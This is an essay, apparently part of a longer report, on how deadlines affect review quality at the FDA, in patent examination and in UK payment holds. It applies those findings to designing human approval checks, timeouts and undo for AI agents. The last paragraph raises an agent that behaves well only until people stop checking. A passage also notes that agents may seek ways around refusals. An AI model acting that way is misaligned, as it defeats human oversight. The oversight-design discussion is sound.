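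Before 1992, FDA drug reviewers had no time limit, and critics complained that they were too slow. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more staff, and in return the agency accepted deadlines counted from the date a company submits its application. Reviewers had 12 months for a standard drug and six for a priority drug, one that improves significantly on existing treatments or treats a condition with no satisfactory alternative. After 1997, the limit for standard drugs was ten months.

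*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes how the FDA's review deadlines worked up to 2008. The agency had to review nine out of ten drugs on time. If it fell short, it faced embarrassment, pressure from Congress and the possible loss of tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff. The penalty was lopsided because anyone can see a missed deadline at once, while the harm from a poor approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. Reviewers also had less reason to hurry once a deadline had passed, because a late drug could no longer count towards the target.

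If the penalty mattered, approvals should cluster just before the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tested this on 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the rate of approval among drugs still waiting for a decision. The table gives their estimates for priority drugs after the law.

| Month of review | Rate of approval, compared with the same month before the law |
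|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 1.2 times |
| 6 (the deadline) | 17.5 times |
| 7 | 11.1 times |
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 9.7 times |

Carpenter and colleagues describe these ratios as relative to a common baseline. But each month's estimate for the years before the law is the reciprocal of that month's ratio, so the ratios appear to compare the two periods. The sixth month stands out on either reading. The high figures for months seven and nine show that approvals didn't dwindle after the deadline, though Carpenter and colleagues' focus on month eight might suggest they did.

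Standard drugs provide better evidence that the deadline caused the pile-up, because Congress shortened their deadline from 12 months to 10. Before the change, the estimate was 11.7 for the twelfth month and 0.4 for the tenth. Afterward, it was 3.8 for the twelfth month and 7.8 for the tenth. A general change in how the FDA worked would be unlikely to move the peak by exactly two months.

### Were the last-minute approvals less safe?

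Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the finding, and Cohen and colleagues note that later evidence challenges its robustness. Any such comparison is open to confounding, meaning that some other difference between the two groups of drugs, such as the diseases they treat, could produce the gap.

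The 2012 paper covers a longer period, analysing 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, and adjusts for differences in the disease, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year of application. The ranges in the table follow from the standard errors that Carpenter and colleagues report.

| What happened after approval | Odds ratio for drugs approved in the last two months | 95% range |
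|---|---|---|
| The label gained a black-box warning, the most severe kind | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| The drug left the market for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| The company stopped selling some form of the drug | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

An odds ratio compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of other drugs later received a black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15% of the last-minute approvals did. The figure for withdrawals is much less certain because the FDA rarely withdraws a drug, so a few cases can change the estimate a lot.

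Another study, in the medical journal JAMA, found a smaller gap. It followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years, and only three of them left the market for safety reasons. Safety problems of all kinds were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to their deadline, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.1, according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. That group consisted of 52 drugs approved within 60 days of the deadline, according to a BMJ summary. The two studies share some drugs, so their results are only partly independent.

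In the JAMA study, drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had less than half as many safety problems as the rest, so speed alone doesn't seem to have been the problem. Perhaps the FDA approves drugs faster when the evidence for them is clear.

That possibility is also the most serious difficulty for the deadline studies. If reviewers approve an easy drug in month seven and argue over a worrying one until month ten, the worrying drug is more likely to cause trouble later, however carefully they review it. In a supplementary analysis, Carpenter and colleagues compared last-minute approvals with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before 1992, when there was no deadline, and got similar results. This comparison helps because reviewers argued over difficult drugs then too. But methods of detecting harm after approval improved between the two periods, which could make the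 drugs approved under deadlines look worse.

According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, FDA officials point out that priority drugs treat more serious conditions, so "a greater degree of inherent risk is medically acceptable". But Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for priority status and found much the same safety gap among priority and standard drugs.

In the officials' own study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues found that most information that is easy to measure during a review did not predict later safety problems, apart from priority status and a black-box warning at approval. They suggest that reviewers may be unable to foresee these problems from the data they have. If so, another month of review would not help, just as another minute would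 not have helped the volunteers who saw only a short description of an agent's action.

However, reviewers can notice things that are hard to quantify, and rushing could do harm by making a drug's label worse. In a 2003 survey by the government's Inspector General, FDA staff worried that deadlines made them "rush to finalize drug labels" and limited their consultation with outside experts. A black-box warning that comes two years late may correct a label that reviewers rushed. Carpenter and colleagues found that expert committees reviewed a smaller share of drugs after the deadlines began. Committees also seemed to review a smaller share of last-minute approvals than of other drugs, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

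The pile-up of approvals before the deadline is therefore well established. The last-minute approvals probably also had more safety problems, perhaps about twice as many, since a second group of researchers found a gap too. It is unclear how much of that gap the deadline caused. Even if the deadline caused the whole gap, it could still have done more good than harm by getting useful drugs to patients sooner, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge.

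The penalty gave the FDA little reason to find safety problems quickly. In the JAMA study, the median time from approval to a drug's first safety problem was 4.2 years, and by then the agency had long since received credit for meeting the deadline.

### A surge every December

Drug regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen and colleagues collected approvals from the United States, several European authorities, Japan, China and South Korea, mostly from 1980 to the mid-2010s. December accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year.

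American regulators also approved about 45% more drugs between the 21st and the end of the month than in either of the two earlier ten-day periods. The last period is slightly longer, but that explains only a small share of the difference. In the week before Thanksgiving, approvals rose in the United States but not in other countries. In the week before Lunar New Year, they rose in Asia but not in America or Europe.

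These dates don't depend on the review clock, which starts whenever a company submits its application, and they don't match the FDA's reporting year, which ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think regulators want to finish pending work before a natural break. This would be a deadline effect without a formal penalty, although regulators may still worry about how their yearly total looks.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same diseases approved in the same year. The gap appeared in both American and European data. It was larger in years when regulators had left more of their approvals until December, which fits the idea that they were rushing.

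Cohen and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that regulators save difficult drugs for the end of the year, but drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or biological targets. The second was that companies time risky applications so that the decision falls in a busy month. The researchers worked out when each American application was due. Drugs due in December had no more adverse effects than others, while those approved in December had more, so the timing of applications is an unlikely cause.

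The study's main weakness is that it measures safety by reports of suspected adverse effects from doctors, patients and companies. A popular drug will attract more reports than an obscure one even if it is safer. The American results held up when Cohen and colleagues adjusted for how widely people used each drug, but they had no usage data for Europe.

Their estimate of lives lost is more speculative. Regulators in the United States and the European Union approved about 77 drugs each December, and drugs from other months averaged about 1,200 reports each, so an extra 20% would be roughly 18,500 reports. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. The calculation attributes every extra report to rushed review and leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug earlier. Regulators may also be too cautious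 in general, in which case relaxing somewhat would help patients, though there is no medical reason to do so just before a holiday.

### Patent examiners and the two-week quota

A patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, then either grants the patent or writes a rejection explaining what is wrong. The applicant can respond to the first rejection by disputing it or narrowing the claims, and the examiner then reconsiders the application.

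At the US Patent Office, examiners must earn a certain number of credits every two weeks. For most of the period researchers have studied, an examiner earned one credit for the first review of an application and another when the office granted the patent or the applicant gave up. An examiner who repeatedly falls short can lose bonuses, promotion and eventually the job. The office also checks totals every quarter, which gives examiners a chance to catch up.

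Frakes and Wasserman (2016), in *Procrastination in the Workplace*, examined nearly 2 million patent applications and found that examiners completed almost half of their first reviews on the last day of the two-week period. If examiners had spread their reviews evenly over the working days, the share would have been 10%. The last-day share fell to 35% for second reviews and 11% for third reviews. This fits procrastination, because the first review, which requires the examiner to understand the invention from scratch, is the most tedious.

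Frakes and Wasserman expected hurried examiners to issue what patent lawyers call "shotgun" rejections. For example, an examiner might claim that an invention isn't new and cite an article that doesn't describe it. The applicant can easily point out the mistake in the next round, and by then the examiner may have had time to do a proper search. But an examiner who hastily grants a patent can't take it back and search again.

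Frakes and Wasserman's later paper, *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (2024), gives the clearest figures. The figures run from 2008 to 2010 and cover senior examiners, who can sign off their own decisions.

| | First review on the last day | First review on another day |
|---|---|---|
| Granted at the first review | 5% | 23% |
| Granted in the end | 74% | 78% |
| Average time from first review to final outcome | 333 days | 252 days |
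| Final decision conflicted with the European one | 33% | 32% |

For the last row, Frakes and Wasserman looked only at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European Patent Office, about a third of the applications. That office has similar standards but spends much more on each application. They counted an American decision as an error if the European examiners decided the other way. European examiners make mistakes too, but there is no obvious reason for those mistakes to depend on which day an American examiner finished a first review.

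The hurried first reviews were much harsher than the rest, but the final decisions were about as accurate. Applicants waited about 80 days longer on average. The delays also hurt the public, because extra rounds of review keep examiners from new applications. In the earlier paper, Frakes and Wasserman estimated that these delays could account for as much as 17% of the growth in the office's backlog.

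Procrastination seems to explain the pattern better than the difficulty of the cases examiners left until the end of the fortnight. Harder cases would deserve more rejections, and the late applications did tend to make broader claims. But the pattern hardly changed when Frakes and Wasserman adjusted for the number and length of the claims. Last-day reviews and weak rejections also both increased when examiners started working from home, which they did at different times. Less supervision could easily encourage people to put work off, but it wouldn't make their cases harder.

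### Less time for the whole job

Another study of the same office seems to contradict this. Frakes and Wasserman (2014) found in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* that examiners with less time approved more patents.

This study looked at the total hours an examiner has for an application. The office cuts those hours as the examiner rises through the pay grades. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, a grade 7 examiner had 45.1 hours and a grade 14 examiner had 23.4. In compound tools, a simple field, the hours fell from 19.7 to 10.2.

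Senior examiners might be more generous for other reasons, so Frakes and Wasserman used 1.4 million applications to follow the same examiners through their promotions, adjusting for years of experience. As the hours allowed per application fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less and issued fewer rejections for obviousness, which take a long time because the examiner often has to combine several earlier documents. Owners renewed the resulting patents less often, and later patents cited them less, which suggests that the additional patents were lower in quality.

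Examiners also get less supervision as they are promoted, which could affect their decisions too. But supervision is reduced only at the top grades, while every promotion cuts the hours allowed per application.

The two findings are consistent because an examiner can postpone work past a deadline but can't exceed the total hours allowed. Suppose an examiner has 20 hours for an application and has spent only two of them when the fortnight ends. A weak rejection earns the credit today and leaves 18 hours for later. Now suppose the office allows only ten hours in total, and the document that would rule out a patent takes 12 hours to find. The examiner can still postpone the search, but will never have time to finish it. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't find grounds to reject it must grant it.

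A short deadline therefore pushed examiners towards the answer they could correct later, while a shortage of total time pushed them towards the answer the law requires when they find nothing wrong. These results don't support a general rule that hurried people approve or that they refuse. A hurried user's response to an AI agent's request for approval would depend on similar details. She might refuse if the agent will ask again tomorrow, but approve if refusing means explaining what is wrong with the plan.

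FDA reviewers could also choose a decision that could be corrected later, by rejecting a doubtful drug before the deadline and sending the work back to the company. They may often have done so, but the drug studies include only drugs that the agency eventually approved, so they can't show whether deadlines also led to hasty rejections.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that drug regulators might nevertheless lean towards approval because politicians and the press count approvals, companies and patients complain about rejections, and nobody can see the harm a rejected drug would have done. A regulator can correct a bad approval by changing the label or withdrawing the drug, but patients will already have taken it. By contrast, a patent applicant who receives a weak rejection loses a few months.

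### Rewarding speed every day

In 2011 the Patent Office tried to stop examiners from leaving so much until the last day. It kept the two-week quota but added a score based on the average number of days an examiner took to complete each step, so finishing on day five now counted for more than finishing on day 14. The score made up 20% of the examiner's performance rating. Examiners who met the targets could earn a quarterly bonus of 0.25% to 0.75% of salary, and another 0.5% to 1% for meeting them consistently over a year.

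Frakes and Wasserman's 2024 paper compares the three years before the reform with the three years after it. Among senior examiners, the share of first reviews completed on the last day fell from 41.5% to 21.4%. Most of the drop came within weeks of the new score taking effect, so a gradual change in habits is unlikely to explain it.

The weak rejections disappeared too. Examiners now granted 18% of applications at the first review, whether they finished that review on the last day or earlier. Applications reviewed on the last day still took longer to reach a final outcome, but the gap shrank from about 80 days to 22. Some bunching remained, with examiners completing about twice as many reviews on the last day as an even spread would produce, but perhaps they no longer had enough unfinished work that day to need a shortcut.

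Daily pressure could have made examiners slightly careless all the time, which comparing one day with another wouldn't show. Comparing average accuracy before and after 2011 isn't a good test either, because technology, applicants and office policy also changed. Frakes and Wasserman therefore needed a comparison group.

The researchers compared senior examiners at grade 14 with junior examiners at grade 11 and below. The reform applied to both groups, but junior examiners received credit only after a supervisor signed off their work, so they had less control over how many days it took. Senior examiners had full control, so the reform should affect them more strongly. The researchers left out grades 12 and 13 because the reform also changed when those examiners received credit.

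The method measures how the gap between the two groups changed. If reviews became 10% shorter for senior examiners and 4% shorter for juniors, the difference of about 6% would be evidence that the reform worked. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new type of application, would cancel out.

Before 2011, senior and junior examiners followed similar trends. Afterwards, total review times fell further for senior examiners, who also granted relatively more patents at the first review. Their error rate, again judged against European decisions, did not rise relative to that of juniors. Speed also improved most in the units where examiners had left the most work until the last day, as we would expect if the gains came from rushing less of the work.

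The comparison is limited because the reform affected both groups. If daily pressure had raised everyone's error rate by two percentage points, the gap between the groups would not have changed and the method would have shown no harm. It can detect harm only if accuracy fell more among senior examiners, who felt the new incentives more, than among juniors.

In the raw figures, senior examiners' decisions conflicted with European ones in 32.4% of cases before the reform and 28.8% after it. Other changes may have contributed to that fall, but they probably would not have hidden a large general loss of accuracy. The number of senior examiners also did not fall relative to juniors, as it might have if many had found the daily scoring too stressful.

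## Choosing when to ask and how long to wait

In its 2011 reform, the Patent Office changed how it rewarded speed. People who design checks on AI agents have more options. They can choose what the user approves, how long the question stays open, what happens if nobody answers, and whether anyone can reverse the action afterwards.

### What a check costs and saves

A check is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. With a check in place, the expected loss is

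p(1 − d)H + (1 − p)fC + c,

where p is the chance that the action is bad, d is the share of bad actions the check stops, and H is the harm from a bad action that goes ahead. The false-stop rate f is the share of good actions that the check blocks, C is the cost of each false stop, and c is the cost of checking.

This example uses invented numbers and measures all losses in minutes of the user's time. One job in 50 goes badly wrong and loses her 1,000 minutes of work, or about 17 hours. A false stop takes 20 minutes. She can review the agent's plan, check the final action just before it runs, or do both.

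| Arrangement | d | f | c | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Last-second check | 0.3 | 0.02 | 1 | 15.4 |
| Plan review | 0.5 | 0.05 | 4 | 15.0 |
| Both, if independent | 0.65 | 0.069 | 5 | 13.4 |

The plan review catches many more mistakes than the single late check, but it also takes longer and blocks more good jobs, so the two come out nearly equal. This comparison is for jobs with one risky action. If a job had ten risky actions, the late checks would take ten minutes in total, while the plan review would still take four.

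The last row assumes that the late check catches 30% of the mistakes the plan review missed, the same share it catches overall. If both checks tend to miss the same mistakes, doing both can be worse than doing either one alone.

| Share of the plan review's misses that the late check catches | Total caught | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 16.4 |
| 30% (independent) | 65% | 13.4 |
| 60% (no overlap) | 80% | 10.4 |

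With these numbers, adding a late check to a plan review is worthwhile if the check catches at least one in seven of the mistakes that the review missed. That seems achievable when the user sees the exact files, but less likely when the user sees only a summary of the plan they already approved.

Habituation can make a check worthless. If the user stops only 5% of bad actions, about the rate for Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, the formula gives the last-second check an expected loss of 20.4, slightly more than with no check. A check can also be worthless when mistakes are rare or minor. With the original 30% detection rate, the last-second check is worth the minute it takes only if more than about one action in 215 is bad.

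### A plan, an action or a rule

An agent should therefore ask about only some of its actions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) take this view in the report of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which sets out priorities for AI safety research and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents says people can't approve every action in a long job, and recommends asking at set points chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Singapore's framework for agents, which the report cites, lists four occasions for asking: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. These recommendations draw on expert opinion and company practice, and the report doesn't measure how much harm they prevent.

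Reviewing a plan suits catching mistakes about the goal, and rejecting a plan wastes little work. Users of Claude Code already reject plans much more often than single actions. Asking about a single action suits irreversible steps, where the details matter most.

A standing rule lets the user decide in advance, without hurry, about a whole class of actions. But the user has to foresee what the agent will do, and in Yan's experiment people who wrote their own rules let through the most overreach. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was working, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write policies. Each click on "always allow" widened the agent's access, and no product had a systematic way to narrow it again.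 Having a model write the rules doesn't solve the problem either, since one such system they cite missed about 29% of the rules it needed.

Wang and colleagues think the popularity of these controls shows that people judge an agent's actions more reliably than current automated methods do. Popularity is weak evidence for this, because approval prompts are also easy to build and companies can copy each other. Claude Code has since made an automated check its default.

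Standing approvals are safer when they are narrow. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises companies to tie each one to a specific command or resource, keep it revocable, and exclude the riskiest operations or reconfirm them regularly. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) suggests showing users exactly what an approval will cover before they save it. On a phone, where the full text may not fit, "always allow" should apply only to the current request.

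### How long to leave the question open

Extra time is useful only if it improves the answer. In the example above, each additional percentage point of detection saves 12 seconds. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, giving people 15 more seconds raised their rejection rate for wrong predictions by 19 percentage points. If a user's checks improved by the same amount, the extra time would save her almost four minutes on average. But if only one action in 10,000 were bad, the same improvement would save about one second, so she would be better off not looking at all.

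This supports letting people take longer to review risky actions, but it doesn't justify a countdown, because a user at an approval gate can already stop when she has seen enough. A time limit makes sense when circumstances impose one, as V1 does during take-off, or when unanswered requests hold up other people's work.

HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the documentation for software that lets AI agents act on factory equipment, warns against waiting longer for an answer than the interval between the agent's runs. An agent that runs every five minutes and waits an hour could have twelve requests open at once. Shortening the wait reduces the number of open requests but gives each reviewer less time. Running the agent less often, or asking only about doubtful cases, would avoid that trade-off.

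### When nobody answers

Joshi tested ten agent harnesses, the programs that turn a model's replies into actions, and could see how five of them handled an unanswered approval request. Four of the five waited with no time limit. The figure comes from Joshi's own notes, which don't name the products or record their versions, so it is only a rough indication of how common this is.

Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, also keeps a request open for as long as the program is running, because refusing it automatically after a timeout would mean answering for the person. Sending a single reminder after a delay is a possible compromise, but the job can still stall. Closing the program may also record the open request as a refusal, even though nobody refused it.

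Scheduled jobs need a different rule, since nobody may see a question asked at 3 am. Joshi recommends that the harness immediately refuse any action that would need approval and tell the model that nobody is available to give it. A bare "denied" may lead the model to try again or look for a way around the refusal. Joshi bases this partly on reasoning and has not fully tested it.

AWS, by contrast, considers waiting indefinitely a design mistake. It recommends a time limit, after which the system should ask a second reviewer or a manager, or fall back to a safe option, typically blocking the action. The two recommendations suit different settings. A developer who returns from lunch to a paused agent has lost only an hour of its work, but in a company's approval process, a customer may be waiting and a colleague may be able to answer instead.

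HiveMQ's software can also treat silence as consent. By default, a new agent doesn't ask for approval. Once the customer sets it up to ask, an action can run in one of three ways.

| Setting | Suggested use | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk actions, such as logging a reading | The agent doesn't ask |
| Supervised | Reversible actions, such as changing an alarm threshold | The agent follows the timeout rule the customer chose |
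| Controlled | High-impact actions, such as deleting records | The agent doesn't act |

If the customer chooses no timeout rule, a supervised action goes ahead by default after five minutes unless someone vetoes it. The request looks as if it needs approval, so someone who sees "Approve?" and doesn't reply may reasonably believe that nothing will happen. HiveMQ's sample question for a supervised change also reads "I adjusted the threshold" while the agent is still waiting for an answer, so a reviewer might not realise that the change can still be stopped.

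For unstaffed hours, HiveMQ suggests options such as alerting someone on call or running the agent only when staff are present. It also suggests letting the agent go ahead after a short timeout, but only for actions that are acceptable without approval. It would be quicker and more honest not to ask about those actions.

### When refusing does harm

Blocking an unanswered request can be more dangerous than allowing it, even though blocking seems cautious. The expected loss is pH if the action goes ahead without an answer and (1 − p)L if it is blocked, where L is the loss when a good action doesn't happen. The figures below are again invented.

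| | Deleting old files | Stopping a faulty production line |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is wrong | 2% | 10% |
| Loss if a wrong action goes ahead | 1,000 | 50 |
| Loss if a right action doesn't happen | 5 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss from acting | 20 | 5 |
| Expected loss from refusing | 4.9 | 900 |

Refusing is better than acting in the case of the files, because they can wait until tomorrow. Refusing is far worse than acting in the case of the production line, which can't wait, even though the agent is more likely to be wrong about it.

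HiveMQ's documentation includes an example close to the second column. An agent finds that a measurement has failed its quality checks and requests an emergency stop. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the system rejects the request and the line keeps running. The result may only be more faulty goods, but the same rule would be unacceptable if the fault could injure someone. HiveMQ recommends explicit approval for high-impact actions, such as stopping a line. But impact alone is a poor basis for a timeout rule, because not acting can also have a high impact.

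A manager could approve protective stops of this kind in advance, under conditions written while nobody is in a hurry. Inagaki proposed this for automatic life-saving actions.

Actions the agent asks about without getting an answer may also be wrong more often than its actions in general, because a well-designed agent asks mainly when it is in doubt. If 10% of the deletions it asks about are wrong, deleting without an answer has an expected loss of 100, while refusing still has an expected loss of less than 5.

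Often there is a better option than acting without approval or missing the deadline, as when an automated car stops somewhere safe because its driver hasn't responded. If a full disk will halt a database at midnight and the user hasn't answered, the agent could move the old files to another drive. That frees the space and lets the user decide in the morning whether to delete them. The fallback has to be something the user would accept without being asked, and the agent needs to start early enough to finish it.

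### Making the action reversible

Undo reduces the harm of a wrong approval instead of the chance of one. Suppose the agent keeps a copy of everything it changes, which costs one minute per job, and restoring the copy costs 20 minutes. If the user notices 80% of bad jobs while the copy still exists, then with no other check the expected loss is

0.02 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 1,000) + 1 = 5.3.

That is less than half the loss with both checks but no undo. But if she notices only 30% of bad jobs in time, the loss rises to 15.1, about the same as with the plan review alone.

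Undo therefore works best for obvious damage, such as missing files, which most users in Zhong and colleagues' reports noticed at once. A user may not discover a wrong figure in a spreadsheet until long after the copy has been deleted, and keeping copies for longer helps only if someone eventually checks the figures.

Other people may also act on a result before the user can reverse it. HiveMQ suggests asking how long it would take to restore the previous state and whether anything outside the system would use the result first. An email to a customer is effectively irreversible by that test, even though the sender can delete it from the outbox in a second.

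On a long job, users need a way to reverse several related actions at once. If an agent has renamed 300 files and then updated the links between them, undoing only the last step leaves the links broken. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions into chunks that a user can reverse together. They also recommend placing the stop and undo controls outside the agent's reasoning, so that the agent can't interfere with them.

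### Holding a payment the customer has approved

Bank transfers are hard to reverse once a fraudster has moved the money on, so UK law gives banks more time before some transfers go through. The rule targets scams that trick victims into authorising payments. The bank uses the extra time to check whether the customer's approval can be trusted.

A bank must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) let the bank wait longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. The rule took effect on 30 October 2024 and covers sterling payments within the UK that the customer starts.

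| Deadline after the bank receives the order | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| End of the next business day | The bank must have its grounds for suspicion, and must normally have told the customer about the delay, the reasons and what it needs from them |
| End of the fourth business day | The delay must end, and the bank should end it sooner if it can |

An official memorandum reproduced by Better Regulation describes the permitted payment delay as up to a further 72 hours. Because the rule counts business days, a payment ordered on a Friday could wait until the following Thursday.

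The bank can use the delay only to contact the customer or someone else relevant and decide whether to make the payment. Unlike a countdown that just makes people wait, the delay lets the bank gather new evidence and gives the customer time away from the fraudster to reconsider. A fraudster can coach a victim through a warning screen, but may find it harder to keep up the deception for three more days.

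The rule also discourages unnecessary delay by making the bank cover any charges and interest that the delay causes, whether or not the payment eventually goes through. Under a separate rule that began on 7 October 2024, fraud victims can reclaim up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. The bank therefore has a financial reason not to approve a suspicious payment without checking it, whereas the drug regulators' deadlines mainly penalised delay.

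Scam losses have fallen since then, but there is no good evidence that the holds are responsible. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that average monthly losses over the UK's main instant-payment system were about 21% lower in the first year of the repayment rule than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. It attributes at least part of the fall to that rule, because losses fell most at the banks that previously had the highest fraud rates. The evaluation could not control for other influences, and it lists the payment holds among policies outside its scope. The two rules began 23 days apart, so comparing losses before and after October 2024 can't separate their effects.

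It is also unclear whether three extra days is the right length. UK Finance's *Roundtable UKF paper on risk based approach to sending payments* quotes a Treasury request for any analysis of how the length of a delay affects fraud prevention, which suggests officials lacked a firm answer. Banks could help by publishing how many customers cancel on each day of a hold. If nearly all cancellations happen on the first day, the later days mostly inconvenience people making genuine payments.

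In a survey reported by the UK's payments regulator (PSR, 2025), people said they would accept slightly slower payments to keep their money safe. They may feel differently when their own house purchase is waiting on the payment, and the compensation for charges and interest wouldn't cover a lost sale.

A similar hold could suit an AI agent's larger payments or deletions, as long as something useful happens during the wait. For example, the agent could send the user a list of the affected files that evening, or ask a colleague who knows what the files are. Delaying every action would be much less attractive. A 25-second pause on each of 100 requests a day would take 42 minutes, and the user would probably spend much of that time looking at something else.

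### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can step in when the first doesn't respond, which is why AWS recommends passing unanswered requests to another person. A second reviewer can also catch the first one's mistakes, but this works better when the two tend to miss different things. Two reviewers who each catch 30% of bad actions would together catch 51% if their misses were unrelated, but only 30% if they missed the same ones.

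In Anthropic's tester study, testers blocked 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. They would have blocked about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's. Perhaps the commands that got past auto mode also looked more harmless to people.

Adding a second reviewer who sees the same short message under the same pressure may therefore achieve little. The second reviewer is more likely to help if they see different evidence or answer before learning the first reviewer's decision. For example, one person could check whether the user wanted the old files removed, while the other opens a sample of them.

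The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's provision on human oversight, bars organisations from acting on an identification by a remote biometric system, such as face recognition in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who merely countersigns adds little. Article 14 is a legal rule, though, and doesn't show that two reviewers catch enough mistakes.

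### What Article 14 requires and when

The rest of Article 14 applies to all systems the AI Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

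Article 14 sets no minimum time for a reviewer's decision, no maximum wait and no timeout rule. One can argue that it implies some minimum, because nobody can oversee a system effectively in two seconds, but the law leaves companies to work out what that minimum is. As with the US policy on autonomous weapons, this flexibility makes a hurried check harder to challenge.

The emphasis on awareness is also a weakness. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A reviewer who understands automation bias may still approve a bad action because the prompt hides the details or 200 more requests are waiting.

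These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in a law signed that July, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

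Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, and the authorities themselves, have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An agent that clears old files from someone's computer would usually not be high-risk, so its developer will mostly still choose how it asks for approval.

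### Relaxing the checks

Many developers want to ask for human checks less often as an agent proves reliable. Bengio and colleagues endorse this idea, which they call graduated autonomy, and say developers should base it on data about the agent's performance.

Only a long run of harmless actions justifies dropping a check. After 300 harmless actions in a row, the true rate of bad ones could still plausibly be as high as 1%. In the earlier example, the last-second check stops being worthwhile when fewer than about one action in 215 is bad. To be reasonably confident that the rate is that low, the user would need to see about 640 harmless actions in a row. If a mistake were ten times as harmful, she would need to see about 6,400.

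Only actions that somebody examined should count, since a user who approves everything will record very few failures. The count should also restart when the agent gets a new model or a different kind of work. Yue's agent, for example, behaved well for weeks on a small inbox and failed on a large one.

People who stop approving individual actions may still be paying attention. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which experienced users let agents act automatically more often but also interrupted them more often. Interrupting can replace approval only if the user notices the problem in time and can repair what the agent has already done, so it makes sense to add an undo feature before removing approval prompts.

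The companion report leaves out agents that deliberately pursue misaligned goals. This is a serious gap for graduated autonomy, because such an agent could behave well only until people stopped checking.
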